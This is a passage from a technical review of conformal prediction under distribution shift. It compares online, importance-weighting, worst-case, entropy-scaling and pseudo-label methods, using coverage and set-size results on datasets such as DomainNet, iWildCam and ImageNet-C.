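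When labels arrive up to n steps late, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests running n copies of its algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives the label from its last turn before its next one. Each copy then sees only one nth of the data. With 30 copies of ACI and γ = 0.005, each copy would see 333 of 10,000 steps, and the guarantee would limit the coverage shortfall to 6.3 points, compared with 0.5 for a single copy with late updates. Other online methods look several steps ahead. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes one of them, Bellman Conformal Inference, which uses predicted future intervals to choose the current one and keeps a long-run coverage guarantee.

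*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can track only a limited number of predictions still awaiting labels and must choose which to drop, so some labels never arrive. For example, a hospital may be able to follow up only 200 patients at a time. If it drops the patients who take longest to recover, the method will hold the target miss rate only among patients who recover quickly.

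In other systems, the method learns the true label only when the prediction set contains it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies this setting. For example, a help desk might offer a list of answers and record which one the customer picks. The ACI update needs to know only whether the set contained the label, so it would still work with fixed calibration scores. But DtACI needs to know how each of its eight copies would have done, and rolling calibration needs the true label's score, which a miss does not reveal.

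Wrong feedback is harder to notice. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) states the usual bound only for feedback without errors. If a system records a fifth of its misses as hits, ACI with a 10% target will bring the recorded miss rate to 10%, but the true rate will be 12.5%.

### Replaying a recording

Every real-data result in this section comes from replaying a recorded stream, which the researchers had in full and released to the method one step at a time. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) even reuses French price predictions stored by Zaffran and colleagues. Replays make comparisons fair because every method runs on the same stream, but they are easier than live use in several ways.

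Experiments on recorded data may use labels sooner than a live system would have them. In their COVID-19 case experiment, Gibbs and Candès made each point forecast a week ahead, but as their formulas are written, the interval for a given day uses scores from the day before, which are not available when the forecast is made. A live system would have to use a threshold about a week older or wait to publish the interval.

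Recorded data may also be cleaner than live data. Health authorities often revise case and death counts for weeks after publishing them, so a live method would compute its early hits and misses from figures that later change. The election experiment released finished county totals one at a time, whereas real results arrive in batches and as partial counts.

Researchers can also tune settings after seeing the whole stream. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 because it gave stable paths for α(t) while adapting to the shifts they saw, and Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani set their controller's constants heuristically. Expert methods depend less on these choices, but they have settings of their own.

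Finally, predictions can change what happens next. A lender that refuses applicants with wide risk intervals never sees whether they would have repaid, and recorded data can't show how a new rule would change the stream. A fair live test would fix all settings in advance, publish each interval before the outcome, and record when each label arrived. It would also have to report set sizes, because adaptive updating can restore coverage by making the sets too large to be practical, as it did on the supply-chain tasks.

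## Reweighting the calibration data and widening the threshold

Online methods use the true outcome of each step. Without those outcomes, a correction has to assume something about the shift. Importance weighting assumes that only the distribution of inputs has changed. Mixture methods assume that the target contains the same groups as the source in new proportions, and worst-case thresholds assume a limit on the size of the shift. These corrections usually restored coverage when experimenters had built the shift to fit the assumption. There is less evidence on natural shifts, and it is less encouraging.

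### The weighted quantile

Importance weighting counts a calibration case more heavily if its input is more typical of the target than of the source. The weight w(x) is the probability of the input x on the target divided by its probability on the source. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use these weights to compute the threshold.

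Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the n calibration scores a share of 1/(n+1). The last share goes to the test case, whose score is unknown and therefore counts as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of shares reaches the target. The weighted version replaces the equal shares with

share of case i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the test input, whose own share is w(x) divided by the same total. The table shows the calculation for five calibration cases and a test case with a weight of 2. The target is 60%, because five cases are too few for 90%.

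| Score | Weight | Running total, equal shares | Running total, weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 50.0% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 66.7% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 83.3% | 80% |
| Infinite (test case) | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary threshold is 0.6 and the weighted one is 0.9. The weighted threshold is higher because the inputs that the model handles badly are more common in the target data. If the weights were in reverse order, the threshold would fall to 0.3.

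The threshold also depends on the test case's weight. If that weight were 6 instead of 2, the five finite scores would make up only 8/14 (57%) of the total weight, and the prediction set would contain every label. At a 90% target, this happens whenever the test case's weight exceeds a ninth of the calibration cases' total weight.

If you see the six cases without knowing which is the test case, each is equally likely to be the test case when the data are exchangeable. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given case is the one from the target is proportional to its weight. The weighted shares are exactly these probabilities, so the 60% guarantee still holds. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the shares unchanged.

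The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the source contains every kind of input that occurs in the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with the label-shift version, which weights each case by how much more common its label has become.

### Airfoils and a shift made to order

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA airfoils, with five inputs such as sound frequency and air speed. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and kept the remaining half for testing. They created the shift by drawing cases from the test half, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁), so they knew the true weights. This sampling favours low frequencies and a thick layer of slowed air over the wing.

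| Method, 90% target | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not shifted | 90.2% |
| Ordinary | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, weights from logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted, weights from a random forest | Shifted | 91.0% |

They estimated the weights from a classifier's odds, as Lin and colleagues later did for exam questions, and tried both logistic regression and a random forest. The random forest sometimes separated calibration inputs from test inputs perfectly, which would have made a weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. Even so, the random forest's weights occasionally produced much longer intervals than those from logistic regression.

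Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from trial to trial. Tibshirani and colleagues explain this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the five-point example it is 64/21.5, or about 3, so the five weighted cases carry about as much information as three unweighted ones. When they ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, with the number of calibration cases reduced to the effective sample size, the spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

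The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, since the design satisfied all of them. Resampling a case doesn't change its measured noise, so the relationship between the inputs and noise stays the same. Every shifted case comes from the same pool as the calibration data. The shift also has exactly the form that logistic regression assumes, and there are only five inputs to learn it from.

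Later papers reused this design. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* again gave importance weighting the true weights, but the paper's own method kept coverage closer to 90% with intervals of similar width. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) uses a steeper version of the same resampling, where the task is to select loud airfoils while limiting the share of false selections. Two weighted procedures stayed within the limit, and three unweighted ones exceeded it.

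### Estimated weights on drawings and photographs

In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) estimated weights on much harder data. Their first experiment used DomainNet, which contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, sketches and infographics. The source was all six styles together and the target was a single style. A second experiment moved from ordinary ImageNet photographs to a mixture of 13 of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

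They also proposed a more cautious version of weighting, which allows for errors in the estimated weights.

1. Train a classifier to tell source from target images, and sort the images into ten bins by the weight it implies.
2. For each bin, count the source and target images and compute a confidence interval for the true weight.
3. Keep each calibration image with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the remaining images resemble a sample from the target.
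4. Allow for the least favourable errors in the weights. Images that the sets miss get the highest weight in their interval, and images that the sets cover get the lowest.
5. Choose the smallest sets whose miss rate, with a margin for sampling error, is at most 10%.

The resulting guarantee is stronger than the usual one, which holds only on average. Coverage is at least 90% for all but one in 100,000 draws of the data.

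The table gives coverage in per cent and the average number of labels per set. The last column is for a worst-case threshold, explained below.

| Target | No weights | Importance weighting | Cautious weighting | Worst-case threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All styles (no shift) | 90.6 / 10.5 | 90.1 / 9.5 | 93.0 / 17.0 | 90.7 / 10.7 |
| Sketches | 85.8 / 13.1 | 88.4 / 18.6 | 92.2 / 40.3 | 98.0 / 141.7 |
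| Paintings | 84.1 / 15.4 | 88.7 / 30.0 | 92.4 / 52.8 | 97.5 / 125.4 |
| Quick drawings | 93.1 / 5.9 | 90.3 / 3.8 | 93.3 / 6.1 | 97.9 / 23.8 |
| Photographs | 92.1 / 8.7 | 91.3 / 7.2 | 93.2 / 11.8 | 96.8 / 47.8 |
| Clip art | 89.5 / 10.2 | 89.9 / 10.9 | 94.0 / 25.7 | 100 / 345 |
| Infographics | 63.7 / 36.4 | 88.6 / 165.1 | 92.2 / 216.4 | 100 / 345 |
| ImageNet-C | 87.3 / 9.3 | 88.9 / 67.0 | 93.9 / 35.8 | 100 / 1,000 |

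Importance weighting brought coverage within 1.6 points of the target in every row. The quick drawings are the best evidence that it adjusted to the shift rather than simply enlarging every set. The ordinary sets there were too large, and weighting shrank them from 5.9 labels to 3.8 while lowering coverage to the target.

On infographics, weighting raised coverage by 25 points, but the average prediction set then held 165 of the 345 labels. The network misclassifies 71% of infographics, so any method that reaches 90% coverage must return large sets.

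Coverage with cautious weighting never fell below 92%. Without a shift, the method raised coverage by only 2.4 points but increased the average prediction set from 10.5 labels to 17.

These shifts are only partly natural. People drew the sketches, but the experimenters created the change in proportions, and the source data already included every target style. Park and colleagues also had 50,000 labelled calibration images for DomainNet, and before calibration they trained the network on unlabelled target images, a step called domain adaptation. This step probably accounts for most of the improvement on ImageNet-C. On another version of ImageNet, altered to fool the network, it cut the error rate from 99.97% to 28.05% before any weighting.

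### Camera traps

The camera-trap dataset iWildCam is a harder test, because its test images come from new locations. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos calibrated a ResNet-50 on 300 labelled images from one group of cameras and tested it on 10,000 from another. They estimated importance weights from 300 unlabelled images of the new locations, but weighting raised coverage only from 79.6% to 80.3%.

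The table shows the results of importance weighting with estimated weights in the experiments so far, all of which have a 90% coverage target. The last column gives the share of the coverage gap that weighting closed. The ImageNet-C rows come from Correia and Louizos, who did not adapt the network beforehand.

| Shift | Origin | Coverage before | Coverage after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
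| Airfoils | Resampled | 82.2% | 91.0% | All |
| Infographics | One part of the source | 63.7% | 88.6% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | Synthetic corruption | 78.7% | 84.0% | 47% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | Synthetic corruption | 58.7% | 71.7% | 42% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Synthetic corruption | 29.8% | 48.2% | 31% |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 79.6% | 80.3% | 7% |

Whether a shift is natural doesn't explain the whole pattern, since weighting also did badly on the synthetic corruptions. Overlap between the source and the shifted data matters more. The source included the resampled airfoils and the infographics, so there were calibration cases to give more weight to. But no sharp photograph resembles a heavily blurred one, and no calibration image shows a new camera's background, so reweighting has no similar cases to give more weight to.

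Estimating the weights is also difficult. Correia and Louizos found it too hard to compare the images directly, so they estimated the weights from the network's scores for all the labels. These weights rely on a different assumption, that images with the same scores have the same chance of each label on source and target. A network that becomes overconfident on new images breaks this assumption, and overconfidence is a common cause of coverage gaps.

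The number of calibration images also differs, with 300 for iWildCam and 50,000 for DomainNet, so the comparison can't show how much each difficulty contributed. The estimation method worked on simulated data with four inputs, where Correia and Louizos's estimated weights gave coverage close to the target, with a slight tendency to cover too little.

### Learning the weights from the scores

Correia and Louizos's own method does not assume covariate shift. Coverage depends only on the scores of the true labels, which are unknown when the target data is unlabelled. But the classifier scores every label, so the true label's score for each image must lie between that image's lowest and highest scores.

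The lowest score from each image goes into one reference distribution, and the highest goes into another. The method adjusts the weights of the calibration cases to minimise an upper bound on the coverage gap, averaged over all nominal levels. The bound depends on how far the weighted calibration scores lie from the two references. A second version uses narrower references, one made from the scores of labels drawn from the network's probabilities and the other from the scores of labels drawn at random. The true scores usually lie between these, but this is not guaranteed.

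The table gives set size and coverage in per cent. The last column uses a threshold set from labelled target data, so it shows the best result any single threshold can achieve.

| Test set | No correction | Lowest and highest scores | Drawn labels | Labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6 / 24.4 | 85.2 / 37.5 | 88.2 / 46.2 | 90.0 / 51.6 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7 / 2.7 | 92.7 / 17.8 | 94.8 / 29.4 | 89.8 / 10.7 |
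| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7 / 3.3 | 89.4 / 72.2 | 93.5 / 123.3 | 89.9 / 80.1 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8 / 3.3 | 74.7 / 151.4 | 84.0 / 265.5 | 89.7 / 338.6 |

On iWildCam, the version with drawn labels closed 83% of the gap, far more than importance weighting. (The paper's text gives gains of more than 7 and almost 10 points for the two versions, but its table gives 5.6 and 8.6.) When Correia and Louizos also changed the mix of species, the method raised coverage from 82.5% to 88.2%, while importance weighting lowered it to 80.1%. These are the best results on a natural shift among the weighting methods covered here. But even the correct threshold gives sets of about 52 of the 182 labels, too many to help a biologist much.

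On mild corruptions (severity 1), the same version overshot the target coverage by almost five points, and its sets were nearly three times as large as necessary. This is partly because the sum of the two distances in the objective is the same wherever the weighted scores lie between the two references, so the method cannot distinguish a weighting that matches the target distribution from one that goes too far. Correia and Louizos warn that the method can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, and they recommend checking for a shift first.

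It also needs enough labelled source data. Correia and Louizos write that 30 examples from each domain already bring meaningful gains, but in their table for iWildCam, 30 calibration images reduced the average coverage gap over all nominal levels only from 11.9 points to 11.2, with a standard deviation of more than four. With 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the gap fell from 13.9 to 5.9. Adding more unlabelled images brought no further improvement.

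They compared their method with one by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which guarantees coverage under any shift in a class the user specifies. Nobody knows the right class for new cameras, so they used a generic one. Coverage on iWildCam fell to 67.7%, even though the average prediction set grew to 110 labels.

### New mixtures of known groups

If the target consists of the same groups as the source in new proportions, a correction needs to learn only the proportions. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues do this with a second classifier that estimates which group an image belongs to. Let λₖ be the estimated probability of group k, nₖ the number of its calibration images and mₖ(q) the number of those that score q or lower. The threshold is the smallest q for which

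Σₖ λₖ mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

One version computes λₖ separately for every image, so the threshold varies from image to image. The other averages λₖ over a batch of test images and uses one threshold for all of them.

The shift was simulated with 100 test sets, each a random mixture of groups of ImageNet photographs. Each group was a broad category of object. The table gives the average coverage across the mixtures, with its standard deviation, for a vision transformer with the threshold score and a 90% target.

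| Groups | Mixtures | Ordinary | Weighted by image | Weighted by batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 groups of 3 classes | Very uneven | 90.5 ± 2.6 | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 91.2 ± 0.6 |
| 26 groups of 3 classes | Milder | 89.9 ± 1.1 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 91.2 ± 0.3 |
| 15 groups of 17 classes | Very uneven | 90.2 ± 2.4 | 90.0 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 0.3 |
| 15 groups of 17 classes | Milder | 90.0 ± 0.9 | 89.9 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.2 |

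Ordinary conformal prediction meets its coverage target on average because the mixtures favour easy groups as often as hard ones. But a user faces only one mixture, so the spread in coverage across mixtures matters more to them. Weighting reduced that spread by a factor of three to eight, though it was already small. Even with very uneven mixtures, the ordinary method's coverage is about 88% at one standard deviation below its average. Wang and colleagues don't report set sizes.

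With 26 groups, the excess of about one point comes from dividing by nₖ + 1 instead of nₖ. Each group has about 75 calibration images, so this raises the required share from 90% to 0.9 × 76/75, or 91.2%. With 425 images per group, the same calculation gives 90.2%. Both figures are within about 0.1 points of the table's values for the batch version.

A third version needs no group labels. For each test image, it keeps the most similar calibration images, 5% or 10% of the total, and weights them by similarity. It also reduced the spread, but Wang and colleagues adjusted one of its settings separately for each network, score and nominal level, using values from 0.20 to 2.05. Smaller values reduced the spread but moved the average away from the target. A user would need labelled examples of several mixtures to choose a value that balances the two.

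All three versions assume that the calibration data contain every group. A camera in a new forest or a hospital with a new scanner is a new group with no calibration images.

### Thresholds for the worst case

Instead of estimating the shift, one can assume a limit on its size and choose a threshold that keeps the desired coverage for every shift within that limit. The worst-case threshold that Park and colleagues tested assumes that the largest weight is at most b, meaning that no input is more than b times as common on the target as on the source. The miss rate can then grow at most b-fold, so a source miss rate of 10%/b is enough for 90% coverage on the target. This requires source coverage of 95% for b = 2 and 99% for b = 10.

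In their table, this method's coverage was always above the target, but its sets held 142 labels for sketches, compared with 40 for cautious weighting. For clip art, infographics and ImageNet-C, they contained every label. The calculation treats every miss as if it fell on the inputs whose frequency grew most, and b has to be estimated from data, so one badly overestimated weight can make the sets useless.

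Wang and colleagues tested a worst-case threshold for mixtures, set by calibrating on the hardest group as if the target data contained nothing else. It reached the target coverage on all 100 mixtures but covered far more than necessary.

As Park and colleagues describe it, the method of Cauchois and colleagues, *Robust validation*, protects against all shifts whose *f-divergence* from the source stays below a chosen limit ρ. An f-divergence is a measure of how much two distributions differ. The best-known example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how such a limit turns into a threshold. If the source coverage is β and the target coverage is z, the divergence between the two domains is at least

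z ln(z/β) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

To guarantee coverage of z = 90%, one finds the β at which this expression equals ρ and uses β as the nominal level on the source. A limit of ρ = 0.02 requires a nominal level of about 95%, and a limit of ρ = 0.14 requires 99%.

The formula also gives a minimum divergence for shifts that have already happened. For the ResNet-50 whose coverage fell from 90% to 81% on ImageNet-V2, the divergence was at least 0.037, and a limit that allowed for it would have raised the nominal level to at least 96%. Kasa and Taylor's results suggest that this would have made the prediction sets larger. Their ResNet-50 sets on ImageNet-V2 averaged 2.5 labels at a nominal level of 90% and 51 at 99% (the latter with a retrained last layer). On the drawings of ImageNet-R, where coverage fell to 50%, the same calculation gives a nominal level of 99.97%, which requires about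 3,900 calibration examples for a finite threshold.

Choosing ρ in advance is difficult. A limit of 0.037 would have looked reasonable after the ImageNet-V2 experiment but would have given no guarantee on ImageNet-R.

*Wasserstein-regularized conformal prediction* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) relates the coverage gap to the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the source scores to obtain the target scores. Correia and Louizos, who propose a competing method, object that its bound is the same for every nominal level and therefore loose for most of them. They add that, in practice, the method applies only when the target is a mixture of several calibration distributions.

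### Checks before deployment

A user can test part of these assumptions with unlabelled target data. The effective sample size measures how many calibration cases the weighted threshold effectively uses. If it is 50, coverage will typically vary by about four percentage points around the target, however large the original calibration set was. The user can also compute the share of test cases with an infinite threshold, for which the method will return every label.

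Estimated weights should also make the averages of the source inputs match those of the target inputs, which is easy to check. If the weighted source images are still brighter on average than the target images, the weights have missed part of the shift.

Verifying that labels still depend on inputs in the same way requires target labels. This assumption held by construction for the airfoil data. It may well have failed for the census data from New York and South Dakota, where weighting narrowed the coverage gap but did not close it.

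The best substitute is to test the correction on the source data. Someone with labelled images from 20 cameras can calibrate on 15, treat the other five as the target, apply the correction without their labels, and then use the labels to measure coverage and set size. Repeating this with different cameras held out shows how much of the coverage gap from a natural shift the method closes and how often it makes things worse. The test is useful only to the extent that the held-out cameras resemble the future ones, but it does use the kind of shift that the correction will face.

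## Adjusting prediction sets with unlabelled data from the new domain

Importance weighting helped little on new camera locations because few calibration images resembled the images from those locations. Other methods use the classifier's predicted probabilities, which often spread more widely across classes when inputs are unfamiliar. These methods measure the spread without labels and enlarge the prediction sets when it increases.

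### Scaling the probabilities by entropy

*Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) proposes *entropy-scaled conformal prediction* (ECP). The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p ln p, summed over all labels. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K labels are equally likely.

1. Calibrate the threshold score on labelled source data. This gives a cut-off c, and the ordinary prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least c.
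2. Run the classifier on a batch of unlabelled target inputs and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Take the 1 − α quantile of these entropies and call it u. With a 90% target, nine in ten inputs have an entropy of u or less.
4. Multiply every probability by u, or by 1 if u is smaller than 1.
5. Admit each label whose scaled probability is at least c.

Suppose that c is 0.10, u is 2, and one image has the probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. The ordinary set contains the first three labels. ECP doubles the probabilities, which raises the fourth to 0.12, so its set contains four labels. A second version multiplies by u², which is 4 here, so its set contains all six. The value of u is larger than this image's own entropy of 1.35 because it comes from the whole batch.

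Multiplying every probability by u has the same effect as dividing the cut-off by u. ECP therefore sets one new threshold for the entire target, and its sets are the same as those of ordinary conformal prediction at a higher nominal level. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta checked this in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. They tuned ECP and a threshold set with labelled target data to the same coverage, and the average set sizes agreed to within 0.04 labels. ECP's performance therefore depends on whether u leads to the right threshold.

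No theorem links u to the ideal multiplier. Kasa and colleagues used target labels to compute the ideal multiplier for many shifts and compared it with u. On mild and moderate shifts, the ideal multiplier grew roughly like u raised to a power between 1 and 2, so they offer a linear and a squared version. On harder shifts, such as ImageNet-R, the multiplier grew faster.

The number of classes also limits how much ECP can lower the cut-off. With two classes, entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so the multiplier is always 1 and ECP has no effect. It would not help with the tumour patches or liver-toxicity predictions described earlier. With ten classes, the squared version can lower the cut-off by a factor of at most 5.3, and with 1,000 classes by a factor of at most 48.

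### Updating the classifier as well

*Entropy base-adapted conformal prediction* (EACP) adds *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts the classifier's parameters while it is in use. For each batch of, say, 64 images, it discards predictions similar to earlier ones and gives more weight to the remaining low-entropy predictions. It then takes one gradient step to lower the weighted entropy and applies ECP to the updated classifier.

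The update can help because a classifier that adapts well gives the true label more probability, and lower entropy means a smaller multiplier and smaller sets. But lowering entropy makes the classifier more confident whether or not its predictions are correct. The cut-off c also still comes from the original classifier, so after the update it no longer guarantees coverage even on source data.

### Results on natural shifts

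Kasa and colleagues set thresholds on source data with a 90% coverage target. Besides the ImageNet collections, they used iWildCam, RXRX1 and FMOW from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts. RXRX1 contains microscope images of cells that received one of 1,139 genetic treatments, and its test images come from new experimental batches. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, with calibration images from 2002–2013 and test images from 2016–2018. The table gives coverage in per cent and the average set size. The classifier is a ResNet-50 except on FMOW, where it is a DenseNet-121.

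| Test set | Frozen threshold | ECP, linear | ECP, squared | EACP, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81 / 2.5 | 86 / 4.2 | 91 / 7.6 | 91 / 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 50 / 3.4 | 61 / 9.1 | 72 / 23.3 | 80 / 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 3 / 3.4 | 10 / 7.4 | 27 / 15.1 | 30 / 19.1 |
| iWildCam | 84 / 3.9 | 84 / 3.8 | 88 / 5.5 | 89 / 5.6 |
| RXRX1 | 84 / 81.8 | 87 / 105 | 90 / 137 | 93 / 177 |
| FMOW | 87 / 6.2 | 93 / 10.3 | 96 / 15.3 | 94 / 16.4 |

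The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the EACP sets on ImageNet-A, 19.1 in one table and 10.1 in another. Its linear ECP figures for iWildCam can't be right, because they make the ECP sets smaller on average than the ordinary sets, and ECP sets always contain the ordinary ones.

On ImageNet-V2 and iWildCam, the squared versions brought coverage to within two points of the target with fewer than nine labels per set. The iWildCam result is not directly comparable with Correia and Louizos's, because their ResNet-50 already produced 24 labels per set before correction.

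ECP doesn't measure how much correction is needed, and on FMOW it corrected too much. Coverage went from three points below the target to six points above it, and the average set grew to two and a half times its size. ECP compares u with 1 rather than with the classifier's entropy on source data, so if u already exceeds 1 on ordinary source images, the sets grow even without a shift.

Coverage on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A remains well below the target. Siahkali and colleagues reimplemented ECP and got 60.9% coverage on ImageNet-R with linear scaling and 72.2% with squared scaling, almost exactly the figures originally reported.

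Better classifiers needed much smaller sets. For ViT-B, squared ECP raised coverage on ImageNet-V2 from 80% to 90% with an average of 2.4 labels. Kasa and Taylor's APS sets, which use no data from the target domain, covered 88% with 9.1 labels for the same type of network. On ImageNet-R, ECP covered 78% with 8.3 labels and APS covered 84% with 27.5. For the ResNet-50 on the same dataset, ECP and APS were nearly equal, at 72% with 23 labels and 71% with 27.

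Test-time adaptation helped the ResNets more than the transformers. On ImageNet-R, adaptation without entropy scaling raised the ResNet-50's coverage from 50% to 62%, but ViT-B's only from 58% to 59%. The adaptation method also mattered. On iWildCam, EACP with Tent, an older and simpler method, covered 85%, less than the 89% ECP reached without adaptation.

### Results on corrupted images

On ImageNet-C, entropy indicates the size of the shift better. The table gives the ResNet-50's coverage in per cent, again with a 90% target. "Adaptation only" updates the classifier and keeps the old cut-off without scaling.

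| Corruption and severity | Frozen threshold | Adaptation only | ECP, squared | EACP, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 1 | 88 | 88 | 94 | 93 |
| Contrast, 3 | 66 | 84 | 89 | 93 |
| Contrast, 5 | 9 | 63 | 60 | 87 |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 50 | 76 | 80 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 7 | 54 | 38 | 84 |
| Motion blur, 5 | 27 | 68 | 68 | 89 |

With a frozen threshold, the ResNet-50's coverage fell to 50% both on photographs with severity-3 Gaussian noise and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. EACP raised coverage to 92% on the noisy photographs but only to 80% on ImageNet-R. This fits the earlier finding that blur spreads out a network's probabilities, whereas a cartoon often makes it confident in a wrong class. A developer who tested EACP only on synthetic corruptions would overestimate its coverage on natural shifts.

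Kasa and colleagues also plotted ECP's coverage at many nominal levels and found that the entropy rule worked for all but the most severe shifts, such as ImageNet-R and contrast at severity 5. At severity 5, adaptation raised coverage from 60% to 87%, recovering most of the remaining loss.

### Comparison with methods that see the labels

Kasa and colleagues also compared their methods with online conformal methods, which receive the true label after every prediction, on a stream of ImageNet images with random types of corruption. The severity either rose and fell gradually or jumped between 1 and 5. The table gives coverage in per cent and average set size. The worst local error is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the coverage in any window of 128 images and the 90% target.

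| Method | Uses target labels | Gradual shift | Worst local error | Sudden shift | Worst local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold | No | 59 / 3.1 | 70 | 59 / 2.8 | 71 |
| ECP, squared | No | 84 / 36.6 | 35 | 82 / 37.5 | 38 |
| EACP, squared | No | 88 / 22.4 | 20 | 86 / 23.1 | 28 |
| DtACI | Yes | 90 / 101 | 7 | 90 / 142 | 9 |
| SAOCP | Yes | 79 / 145 | 24 | 78 / 139 | 28 |

EACP's average coverage was close to DtACI's, with sets less than a quarter of the size. But EACP's coverage fell to about 70% in the worst window of the gradual stream and 62% in that of the sudden stream, while DtACI's always stayed within nine points of the target.

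The comparison of set sizes favours EACP because EACP updates the classifier, while the online methods used the original one. Running DtACI on the adapted classifier would show how much of the difference comes from the better classifier rather than the choice of threshold.

### Predicting the new threshold

*Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) uses unlabelled images to estimate which nominal level on the source would give the desired coverage on the target, such as 90%. Its method, *quantile thresholded confidence* (QTC), uses only the top label's probability, called the confidence.

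1. Find the confidence below which 10% of the target images fall, say 0.30.
2. Count the share of source images below 0.30, say 4%. If the classifier is less confident on the target, this share is below 10%.
3. Find the confidence that 10% of the source images exceed, say 0.99, and count the share of target images above it, say 6%.
4. Take the smaller of the two shares, 4%, as the tolerated miss rate and recalibrate on the labelled source data at a nominal level of 96%.

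QTC needs two estimates because neither works on every shift. If the classifier gives nearly all images a confidence close to 1, the cut-off in the third step is also close to 1 and provides little information about the target domain. This happened with a domain-adapted ResNet-101 on the infographics from DomainNet. The estimate from the third step did not improve coverage there, but QTC as a whole did.

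With a frozen threshold and a 90% target, the prediction sets of a classifier trained on ImageNet covered 64% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch with APS and 38% with the threshold score. The BREEDS shifts change the subgroups within each class, for example from tiger and Egyptian cats in the source to Persian and Siamese cats in the target. APS coverage fell to 68% on one BREEDS data set. Yilmaz and Heckel report that QTC nearly closed the coverage gap for the threshold score on the ImageNet and BREEDS shifts and reduced it for RAPS, but they show these results only as plots.

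They also trained regression models to predict the new threshold from a classifier's confidence, using 90 corrupted versions of ImageNet as training examples. These models did not consistently reduce the gap on natural shifts.

On the infographics, importance weighting did better than QTC when the source contained all six image styles, but QTC did slightly better when the source contained only photographs. This is consistent with the weighting experiments, where overlap between source and target was important.

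QTC provably reaches the target coverage in a simple two-class model. Each input has one reliable clue to its label and one misleading clue, which agrees with the label in most source cases but in fewer target cases. Misses and low-confidence predictions both occur only where the misleading clue disagrees with the label. The shift makes these cases more common without changing anything else about them, so the share of low-confidence predictions grows by the same factor as the share of misses.

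The proof depends on this link. If the misleading clue is right 90% of the time on the source and 50% on the target, the paper's bound requires about 23 million examples to ensure with 95% probability that the estimated miss rate is within one percentage point.

### Treating predictions as labels

Pseudo-label methods calibrate on the target images, using the classifier's top label in place of the true one. They can work without source data, which helps when privacy rules allow a hospital to share a trained model but not its patients' records. Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger (2025) report in *Calibrating Without Labels* that pseudo-label calibration came close to the coverage of calibration with true target labels across more than 100 shifts, and consistently did better than importance weighting.

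Siahkali and colleagues show why calibrating on the classifier's top labels can also fail badly. Their score compares a label with its strongest competitor, so the top label always scores below zero and every other label scores above zero. The calibrated threshold is therefore below zero, and each prediction set contains only the top label or is empty. This means coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, even if the target coverage is higher.

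The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes), with added noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and small shifts in position. The target coverage was 80%. The table also includes ECP with squared scaling and the paper's own *source-tuned* method, which replaces the top label with a random one when the prediction's entropy exceeds a cutoff set using labelled source data. Random labels tend to fit badly, so they raise the threshold.

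| Data and shift | Frozen threshold | Pseudo-labels | Source-tuned | ECP | Labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strongest | 23.9 / 0.41 | 33.4 / 0.80 | 52.5 / 2.27 | 61.7 / 3.11 | 80.3 / 5.52 |
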